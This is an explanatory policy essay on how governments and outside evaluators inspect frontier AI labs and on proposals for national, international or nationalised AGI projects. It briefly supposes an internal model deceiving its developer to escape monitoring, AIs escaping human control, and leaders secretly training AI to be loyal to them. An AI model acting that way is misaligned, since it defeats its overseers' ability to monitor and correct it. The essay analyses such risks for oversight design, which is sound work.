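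Britain set up what is now its AI Security Institute in 2023, and the United States created the body that became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) soon afterwards. Both employ specialists who test models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a weapon or break into a computer network. They can examine internal models if a company agrees, but neither can force a company to cooperate or block a release on its own authority.

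Both institutes can publish their findings, and in 2024 they released joint reports on new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. But companies can ask them to keep commercial secrets confidential, and the public doesn't always hear from the institutes directly. For example, Anthropic itself announced that CAISI's researchers considered Fable's safeguards "extraordinarily strong". Britain's institute could also lose early access to American models if the unpublished US framework limits sharing with other governments.

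**Embedded evaluators.** In October 2026 Anthropic gave six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to an employee's, which should let them study internal models and how the company uses them. Anthropic compared these evaluators to the examiners who work inside large American banks. METR can publish its conclusions without Anthropic's approval, although Anthropic can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

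OpenAI made similar agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in November. Each group's access to OpenAI's internal models depends on the scope of its agreement. The evaluators publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

METR is in a weaker position at Anthropic than examiners are at a bank. Bank examiners work for regulators and have legal authority, so a bank can't dismiss them after a critical report, whereas METR is at Anthropic because Anthropic invited it.

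| Means of inspection | Reaches internal models? | Who can publish findings? | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Doubtful before a model enters the EU market | The Commission, except trade secrets | Yes, within the EU |
| California's SB 53 | Only through company reports | Companies, and the state in anonymized form | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Only through company reports | Companies and a state office | No |
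| UK AI Security Institute | If the company agrees | The institute, within its agreements | No |
| CAISI | If the company agrees | CAISI, within its agreements | Not by itself |
| METR at Anthropic | Yes | METR, with narrow redactions | No |
| Evaluators at OpenAI | Within the agreed scope | The evaluators, subject to redactions and possible delays | No |

Suppose an internal model deceives its developer to escape monitoring. If this seriously increased the risk of a catastrophe, the company would have to report it to California, but the public might learn of it only from an anonymized summary months later. The European Commission might have no authority to investigate. An embedded evaluator could reveal the problem much sooner, but only if the company had given it access to that model. Even then, neither California, the Commission, nor the evaluator could order the company to stop using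 the model internally, at least not without a further legal fight.

The disclosure laws also depend on honest reporting. SB 53 protects employees who report serious dangers and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. That fine is small for a company with billions of dollars in revenue, so protecting employees may do more to discourage concealment.

### Would a state laboratory be easier to inspect?

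Many people worry that private development lets a powerful technology escape public oversight. The gaps in the inspection rules support this concern, since a company can still keep its most capable model from almost everyone outside the company. Moving the work to a government laboratory would give officials direct access, but it wouldn't necessarily give the public or its representatives any.

In 1943 Senator Harry Truman, who led a committee investigating waste in the war effort, began asking about a huge factory that was part of the secret American project to build an atomic bomb. Secretary of War Henry Stimson asked him to stop, and he did. Truman later became vice president but was not fully briefed on the bomb until after President Roosevelt died in April 1945. The secrecy had an obvious military justification, but it also kept almost everyone in Congress from questioning how the government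 was spending about $2 billion.

Secrecy can also keep courts from reviewing a program. For years the National Security Agency collected records of a large share of Americans' telephone calls with the approval of a secret court. People who suspected that the government was collecting their records had little chance of proving it in court until 2013, when a contractor, Edward Snowden, leaked documents that showed the public how extensive the program was. A federal appeals court ruled in 2015 that the law did not authorize it.

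In the Pentagon dispute, by contrast, Anthropic could refuse publicly and sue. Its lawsuits brought internal emails and the government's four-page memo into open court, so anyone can read much of what the two sides wrote to each other. A government laboratory that objected to a military use of its model could not normally sue its own department. Its scientists could resign or complain to Congress, but if the work were classified, they might not be able to explain why.

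This reply applies to secret programs, not to public research in general. The Human Genome Project, for example, released new data every day. A legislature can also make a public laboratory's funding conditional on inspection and publication, while a company may fight such requirements in court. But an AI project with military uses is much more likely to resemble the atomic bomb project than the genome project, because governments would want to keep rival countries from copying it.

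Private ownership doesn't prevent this kind of secrecy either. Once a company supplies a model for classified work, outsiders know little about what happens to it, and the company may know little more. Anthropic's Claude Gov, for example, gave each request a risk score, but Anthropic could not see the scores.

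## Proposals for a state-run AGI project and forecasts of who will build AGI

No government is publicly known to run a project to build AGI. Some people expect governments to take over the work before companies finish it, and others think governments should. Someone can believe that a government would be the better builder and still expect a company to build AGI first, which is roughly what Sam Altman has said.

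### The companies' head start

Companies own the frontier models and employ most of the people who know how to train them. They are also raising large sums for more chips. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, twelve times as much as a year earlier, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). It has committed to about $895 billion in future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure. In November 2025, OpenAI planned to spend about $1.4 trillion on infrastructure by 2033, according to Free Malaysia Today's *OpenAI boss calls on governments to build AI infrastructure* (2025).

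Anthropic and OpenAI don't yet have much of this money. At its third-quarter rate of revenue, Anthropic would need 13 years to meet its commitments, even if it spent nothing on salaries. OpenAI expected a little over $20 billion in revenue for 2025, so its plan would take almost 70 years of revenue at that rate. Both companies are betting on very fast growth. The US government, which spends about $7.4 trillion a year, could raise such sums more easily.

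Time is a harder problem for a government. In its November 2026 *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, predicted that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows the work down. The group gives a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, which would meet most definitions of AGI.

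The Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, took almost three years from the Army's takeover in 1942 to the first test. If the AI Futures Project is right, a government that started now might have only a year or so to recruit a team, get chips and learn methods that companies keep secret, so a new public laboratory would almost certainly be too late. The only quick option would be to take control of an existing company, where mostly the same people would finish building AGI on the same computers.

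The forecast could easily be wrong. Before this update, even the group member who expected such AI soonest gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, and forecasters who have changed their estimates that much could change them back. If AGI takes until the late 2030s, a government will have time to build its own laboratory. The companies' lead is therefore a better reason to expect them to build AGI if it arrives in the next few years than if it arrives later.

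### Aschenbrenner's prediction

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known prediction of a state-run AGI project. Aschenbrenner (2024) expected AI to start doing AI research and to improve itself rapidly until it became superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. He thought a country with superintelligence could overwhelm its rivals, and that no government would leave such a technology to a startup that can't keep out foreign spies. He therefore expected the United States to have "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028.

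Aschenbrenner thought the AI companies would join a national effort more or less voluntarily. He compared the likely arrangement to the Pentagon's relationship with aircraft makers, and he did not expect the government to buy the companies outright. Once they joined, a few hundred leading researchers would move to a secure site.

Others share his worry about spies. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) describes all the leading American laboratories as almost certainly penetrated by the Chinese Communist Party. It also notes that the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, has formally recommended a "Manhattan Project for AGI". The claim about the laboratories is very strong, and outsiders can't check it. Even if true, it shows only that the companies need better security, which a government could provide or require without owning them.

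Military importance doesn't usually lead to state ownership either. Armies depend on steel, electricity and computers, but private companies make most of these and governments buy them. The secret part of a stealth bomber comes late in its production, so the Air Force can protect the design without owning the power stations that supply the factory. If AI models are like electricity, the military can buy them from companies and guard only its own data and the systems it builds around them.

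Aschenbrenner's prediction is more plausible if a frontier model is closer to a finished weapon than to the plans for a power station, which a thief would still have to build. Someone who steals a model's weights can use the model as soon as they have enough chips to run it.

The events of 2026 fit both views. In June, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable and Mythos, treating a general-purpose model as dangerous in itself, but it lifted the ban 18 days later. So far, the government has acted as a worried regulator and a demanding customer, and has shown little interest in running a laboratory.

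Rising costs are another reason to expect a single project, since eventually only a government might be able to pay. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), from Forethought, a research group that studies how societies might handle very advanced AI, argues that high costs mean fewer projects but not necessarily only one. If training AGI cost $300 billion and brought in $900 billion, two companies could split the market and each have $150 billion left after paying for its own training.

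One company might also use its AI to improve the next version so quickly that nobody could catch up. Forethought suggests forcing the leader to sell its rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best model. Effective compute counts better methods as well as more chips. It doubles about every 3.4 months on the estimates used earlier for public models, and at that pace a tenfold limit would keep rivals within about 11 months of the leader. But someone would have to enforce the rule against an extremely powerful company.

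### How well does the Manhattan Project comparison hold up?

The Manhattan Project cost about $22 billion in 2008 dollars over five years, according to the Congressional Research Service (2009), or roughly $33 billion in today's money. In its most expensive year it took 0.4% of the country's economic output and 1% of federal spending. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* puts the cost up to August 1945 at $20 billion in 1996 dollars, about 0.6% of what the United States spent on the whole war.

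Today, 0.4% of an economy of about $32 trillion would be $128 billion a year. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta will spend an estimated $650 billion on AI in 2026, which would cover the cost of the Manhattan Project in less than three weeks at that rate.

The war also made the project easier to hide, because federal spending was then about 40% of the economy, compared with about 23% now. A public project as large as the four companies' AI spending would take almost 9% of the federal budget, which Congress would notice. The project could be much smaller, because the companies duplicate one another's work and use much of their computing power to serve customers, but even a quarter of that sum would be hard to keep secret.

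The Manhattan Project hid its work from almost everyone in Congress but not from the Soviet Union. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, passed on a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and the Soviets tested a near copy in 1949. State control of an AI project may therefore not keep out spies. AI would also be harder to hide, because much of the knowledge is already public. *Who should own AI?* (Khanna, 2026) points out that inspectors can fence off a reactor and track uranium, but nobody can recall AI models that people have already downloaded. The newest models are easier to protect, since their weights are still secret and training them takes huge, visible data centers.

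Private contractors did much of the work on the atomic bomb. DuPont designed, built and ran the plutonium reactors at Hanford in Washington State for its costs plus a fee of one dollar, and gave up any patents. The physicists' design had 1,500 channels for fuel, but DuPont's engineers insisted on adding about 500 more as a precaution. When the first reactor unexpectedly shut down in 1944 because a by-product was absorbing too many neutrons, fuel in the extra channels was enough to restart it.

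The government paid for the Manhattan Project and owned the results, while companies and universities did most of the work. An AGI project could have the same structure. The main difference is that AI companies have the leading scientists as well as the engineers, so a government would depend on them much more than it depended on DuPont, which supplied engineering skill for an idea that came from academic physicists.

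DuPont had no atomic business to lose when it joined the Manhattan Project, and it was glad to leave Hanford in 1946. In a state-run AGI project, OpenAI and Anthropic would have to give up the products that pay for their research. The Constitution would also require the government to pay their shareholders fairly for any property it took. If each company were worth $1 trillion, buying both would cost $2 trillion, about 60 times as much as the Manhattan Project after adjusting for inflation. Google DeepMind would be even harder to take over because many of Google's other businesses use its technology.

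A president can't simply seize the companies either. In 1952 Harry Truman took over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled against him within two months, because Congress had not authorized the seizure.

The government's takeover of the telephone network in the First World War is probably a better precedent for a state-run AGI project than the atomic bomb. The Post Office took control of the network in August 1918, with permission from Congress. AT&T's managers kept running it, and the government compensated the company. Telephone rates went up, the arrangement became unpopular, and the owners got their network back after a year. A wartime takeover of AI companies could work similarly, with officials formally in charge and the existing staff doing nearly everything.

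### Designs for an AGI project

A national project would put one government in charge and probably close or absorb competing efforts in that country. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) examines how the United States might do this and proposes seven features to make it safer. The design relies on officials to manage the work competently and on elected politicians to keep control of a secret and very powerful agency.

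CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, is the usual model for an international AGI laboratory. European governments founded it in 1954, and its members contribute roughly in proportion to their national income. Its annual budget is less than $2 billion, which would not cover the $2.2 billion estimated earlier for one leading training run.

CERN also has little reason to fear spies, since it publishes its results. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, points out that an AGI laboratory, by contrast, would have to protect its model weights while employing people from many countries. He also doubts that it could work as fast as a company. Founding such a laboratory would not stop anyone else from building AGI, so its members would need a separate agreement to end their other projects.

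Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy, has promoted the idea of a "CERN for AI", but he writes in *My recent lecture at Berkeley* that the label could mean anything from an addition to private industry to a replacement for it. He isn't sure he wants to keep using the term.

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) argues that Intelsat is a better model for an AGI project than CERN or the Manhattan Project, because people will use AGI mainly for commercial purposes. Intelsat, an international organization founded in 1964, built a worldwide network of communications satellites. Its member governments invested money, earned a return and had votes roughly in proportion to their shares. It became a private company in 2001.

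Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) outlines a project in which the United States would hold 52% of the shares and eight other founders, including Britain, Japan and the Netherlands, would hold 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries that agree to stop training frontier models, and the rest would be for sale. Members would ban frontier training outside the project.

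The United States could win any ordinary vote alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model's weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders, so the United States could block them but would need many allies to pass them. If every share carried a vote, the nine founders together would have 67% of the votes, barely enough for a major decision. Leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut down the data centers, to stop the United States from ignoring the rules later.

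The project would hire companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind to develop AGI. Even under this treaty, AGI would probably be built in a company laboratory, though governments would pay for it and control the result.

Bostrom's **open global investment** proposal would leave the companies in charge and try to spread their ownership around the world. Anyone could buy shares, including foreign governments, perhaps up to a limit of 20% for any one country. The host government would regulate the companies but promise not to seize them or impose special taxes. Bostrom hopes that rival countries would feel less need to race if they owned part of the leading company. He also hopes that wealthy, influential shareholders would defend the arrangement if the government tried to break its promise.

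Bostrom thinks this could be fairer than an American state project, which would exclude 95.8% of the world's people. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to almost 1, when one person has everything. If all Americans owned equal parts of AGI and nobody else owned any, the coefficient would be 0.96. He estimates that the coefficient for share ownership worldwide is 0.90–0.92.

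The share owned by the top 1%, another common measure, gives the opposite result. If all Americans had equal stakes in the project, the 1% of the world's people with the largest stakes would own about 24% of it, since Americans make up 4.2% of the world population and 1 divided by 4.2 is about 0.24. But the richest 1% already own almost half the world's wealth, and they would probably own at least that share of a company anyone could invest in. Open investment would include more countries but could concentrate the gains among fewer people. Neither calculation accounts for voting power or what governments would do with their tax revenue.

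Bostrom describes his model as close to the status quo, though he adds in the August 2025 version of his paper that he isn't very confident in it. Since then, OpenAI and Anthropic have moved the world closer to the model by taking steps towards selling shares to the public. But the US government has moved it further away by threatening to force Anthropic to supply Claude on the government's terms and, in June, cutting off all of Anthropic's foreign users from two models. Those actions would give a foreign government reason to hesitate if it was thinking of investing instead of competing.

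The simplest option is to let companies keep building AGI under stricter rules. This avoids the cost of a takeover and keeps several independent builders, but it works only if regulators can see what the companies are doing and stop it when necessary. No government can yet do this reliably for internal models, because current inspection powers have gaps.

| Design | Who pays | Who does the work | What has to go right |
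|---|---|---|---|
| National project | One government | Mostly staff from existing companies | Elected politicians keep control of a secret agency |
| CERN model | Several governments | International staff | Members protect the weights and give up competing projects |
| Intelsat model | Governments and other investors | Companies under contract | The United States keeps to the rules once the project succeeds |
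| Open global investment | Investors around the world | One or more companies | The host government respects shareholders' rights |
| Regulated companies | Investors and customers | Several companies | Regulators can inspect and stop internal work |

### One project or several?

In 2024, Forethought analyzed what would change if all Western work on AGI moved into one project, focusing on racing, security and the concentration of power.

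**Racing.** A single Western project would remove the pressure to skimp on safety when another Western developer is close behind, though regulation could also reduce that pressure. Competition has some safety benefits, because rivals examine one another's models and publish safety research to look responsible.

A state-run project could either lengthen or shorten the West's lead over China. Combining all the West's chips might lengthen it and leave time to pause before the most dangerous stage. But China might respond by combining its own chips, and a large government project could be slow and bureaucratic. Politicians who had justified the project as a way to beat China would also find it hard to stop work just as it was about to succeed.

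If several companies are developing AGI, an attacker needs to steal the weights from only one. If five companies each have an independent 10% chance of losing their weights, the chance of at least one theft is 41%. A single project would be safer if its own risk were below 41%, and it would have government protection. But it would also be a more attractive target, so foreign spies might attack it earlier and harder. Forethought thinks a single project would probably be harder to steal from, but it doesn't know whether this would outweigh the stronger attacks. It also thinks the government could protect several companies if it chose to.

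A similar calculation applies to accidents. The more projects there are, the more likely it is that at least one will build an AI that escapes human control. The risks are less independent here, since the companies use similar methods and could all make the same mistake.

Forethought is most worried that a single project would concentrate power. The project would have no Western competitors with the skill to expose wrongdoing, and it would have less reason to sell its best models to everyone else. It would be close to the president. If its leaders secretly trained the AI to be loyal to them, fewer outsiders would be able to detect it. The project could have rules against such abuses, but Forethought asks what would make it obey them once it was more powerful than the people enforcing them.

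The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is some evidence for this concern, since only an independent company could have publicly refused the government's terms. But OpenAI signed its own agreement within hours, so the refusal that competition made possible was not very effective.

Forethought's best guess is that a single project would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power, but Forethought calls the question very uncertain. It expects the difference between a good and a bad version of either arrangement, one project or several, to matter more than the number of projects. That seems right, because a single project overseen by strong courts and legislators could be safer than five companies that no one can inspect, while one run in secret by a few officials could be worse than either.

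Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) is more favorable to governments. It considers an extreme case in which the first AGI improves so fast that whoever controls it could control the world. A company's chief executive might then become a dictator, because corporate boards aren't designed to restrain political power. In that case, Forethought would prefer a project led by a coalition of democracies. It also expects that if a private company built AGI first, the company's government would intervene anyway, but hastily and without allies.

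### The argument over nationalisation in 2026

Supporters of nationalization give different reasons for it. The economists Taimur Baig and Anthony Annett, whose case Khanna summarizes, compare AI to nuclear technology, which governments control because it is useful and extremely dangerous. They also worry that a few companies will gain political power, and they think the public deserves a share of the profits because its data and taxes went into AI. Jacobin's *The Case for Nationalizing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) makes a similar argument about ownership and adds that if taxpayers have to rescue the industry, they should get the companies in return.

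In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (August 2026), Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders suggest that investors may lose patience with the two companies, because frontier models are expensive to train and lose their value within months, and Chinese companies give similar ones away. If that happens, they want the government to turn the research side of both companies into national laboratories, pay the researchers civil service salaries, and run the data centers like public utilities.

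A collapse would solve the problem of the $2 trillion price. As a precedent, the government rescued General Motors in 2009 and ended up with about 61% of its shares. But it left carmaking to the company's managers, and it sold its last shares in 2013, having lost more than $10 billion on the rescue.

The pay proposal is the weakest part of the plan. Companies already hire many researchers away from universities, so any AI company that survived the crash could offer the new laboratories' best people several times their salaries. Schneier and Sanders say dissatisfied employees can leave. If enough did, the government would own models that go out of date within months and lack the people to build the next ones.

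Anthropic's results since August also make a collapse look less likely. Its revenue grew by about 47% in one quarter. But it still made an operating loss, and with $895 billion in commitments, it could quickly get into financial trouble if growth slowed.

In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) argues for nationalization without waiting for a crash, calling AI a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of oligarchs. He cites Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at Anthropic, who put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. Ackerman also attacks a bill Anthropic supports that would let regulators block models that risk killing more than 50 people or doing $1 billion of damage. He reads this as permission to kill up to 50, which is unfair because a threshold for banning a product doesn't make smaller harms legal. His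 stronger point is that people outside the companies can't tell whether warnings like Hubinger's are sincere or meant to impress investors.

If Hubinger's estimate is even roughly correct, it is hard to justify leaving the decision to a few companies. But the estimate supports stopping or slowing the work at least as much as moving it into government. Government employees would face the same technical problem and might race just as hard against China.

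Opponents of nationalisation also disagree with one another. Adam Thierer makes a free-market case in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He thinks people discover which ideas work through competition, and that officials would instead choose which companies and technical approaches to support. He objects to government shareholdings and profit-sharing deals for the same reason, and prefers broad taxes and general regulations. Khanna wants the state to be a referee. He accepts that the case for nationalisation is strongest for frontier models, but expects a government to be slower at building safer AI and sees no reason for it to own the thousands of small companies that use the models.

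Thierer's argument is convincing for most products, since customers can buy a different phone if a company tries a bad idea. People who fear a catastrophe think AGI is different because nobody could try again after an AI had escaped human control. If safety research needs more time, the slower public development that Khanna predicts could even be an advantage.

Jacobin's *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026) describes AI as a tool for cheapening labor and argues that public ownership would not change this. An office worker replaced by a model loses her job whether the model belongs to shareholders or the state, although a government could use the model's profits to support her.

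President Trump and his former AI czar, David Sacks, seem to disagree even about partial government ownership of AI companies. In June Sacks warned against nationalisation and government shares in the companies, while Trump hinted that he liked the idea of shares (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'*). The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, thinks Bernie Sanders's proposed 50% stock tax would probably be unconstitutional.

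### Predictions and preferences

On February 28, 2026, the day after OpenAI announced its agreement with the Pentagon, Altman wrote that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", but that this didn't seem very likely on the current trajectory (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal*). This is the clearest example of a preference that differs from a prediction. The prediction is probably more informative, because the head of a company risks little by endorsing a government takeover he doesn't expect.

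Alex Karp, who runs the defense software company Palantir, holds nearly the opposite view. He said in June that he had been telling other executives for six months that "we're going to be nationalized" (Fortune, 2026). He meant it as a warning, and he thought the companies were inviting nationalization by blaming layoffs on AI.

| Who | Expects the state to take over? | Wants it to? |
|---|---|---|
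| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Yes, in some form by 2027 or 2028 | Yes |
| Forethought, 2024 | Possible but not inevitable | Probably not |
| Altman, February 2026 | Not on the current trajectory | Thinks it might be better |
| Karp, June 2026 | Yes, unless companies change course | No |
| Schneier and Sanders, August 2026 | Only if the companies fail financially | Yes, in that case |

These opinions come without probabilities, so nobody will be able to score them very precisely. They also differ on what counts as a takeover. Aschenbrenner would count a joint venture in which companies keep their staff and owners, while Schneier and Sanders want public agencies. If the Pentagon put guards and officials inside OpenAI in 2028 but left its shareholders alone, and OpenAI then built AGI, both Aschenbrenner and someone who had predicted that a company would build it could fairly say they had been right.

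Who builds AGI and who controls it are separate questions. If AGI arrives within the next few years, company employees will very probably build it. The companies have the people and the models, a new public laboratory would start too late, and even a government takeover or the Intelsat plan would rely on the same teams. The main exception would be if the Chinese state ordered companies to hand over their staff and chips.

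Control is much harder to predict. A theft of model weights, a serious accident or a war could lead Congress to approve within weeks a takeover it would never consider today, as it did with the telephones in 1918. A financial crash could bring a company into public ownership without a dispute over its value. Without such a shock, the government will probably keep adding tests, contracts and security rules while leaving the companies privately owned.

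Who should build AGI remains an open question. Companies are ahead because they could raise money and sell products along the way, but that is little evidence of whether they will take enough care in the final stages of development. A government could be more accountable than a company or much less so, depending on who runs it and who can see what it does.

Timing could also settle who builds AGI before anyone has debated the question. If AI starts to replace AI researchers, it will do so first inside a company, using an unreleased model. A government can't respond to that success until it learns of it, so whether it takes over the project may depend on how soon an inspector, an employee or a spy tells it.
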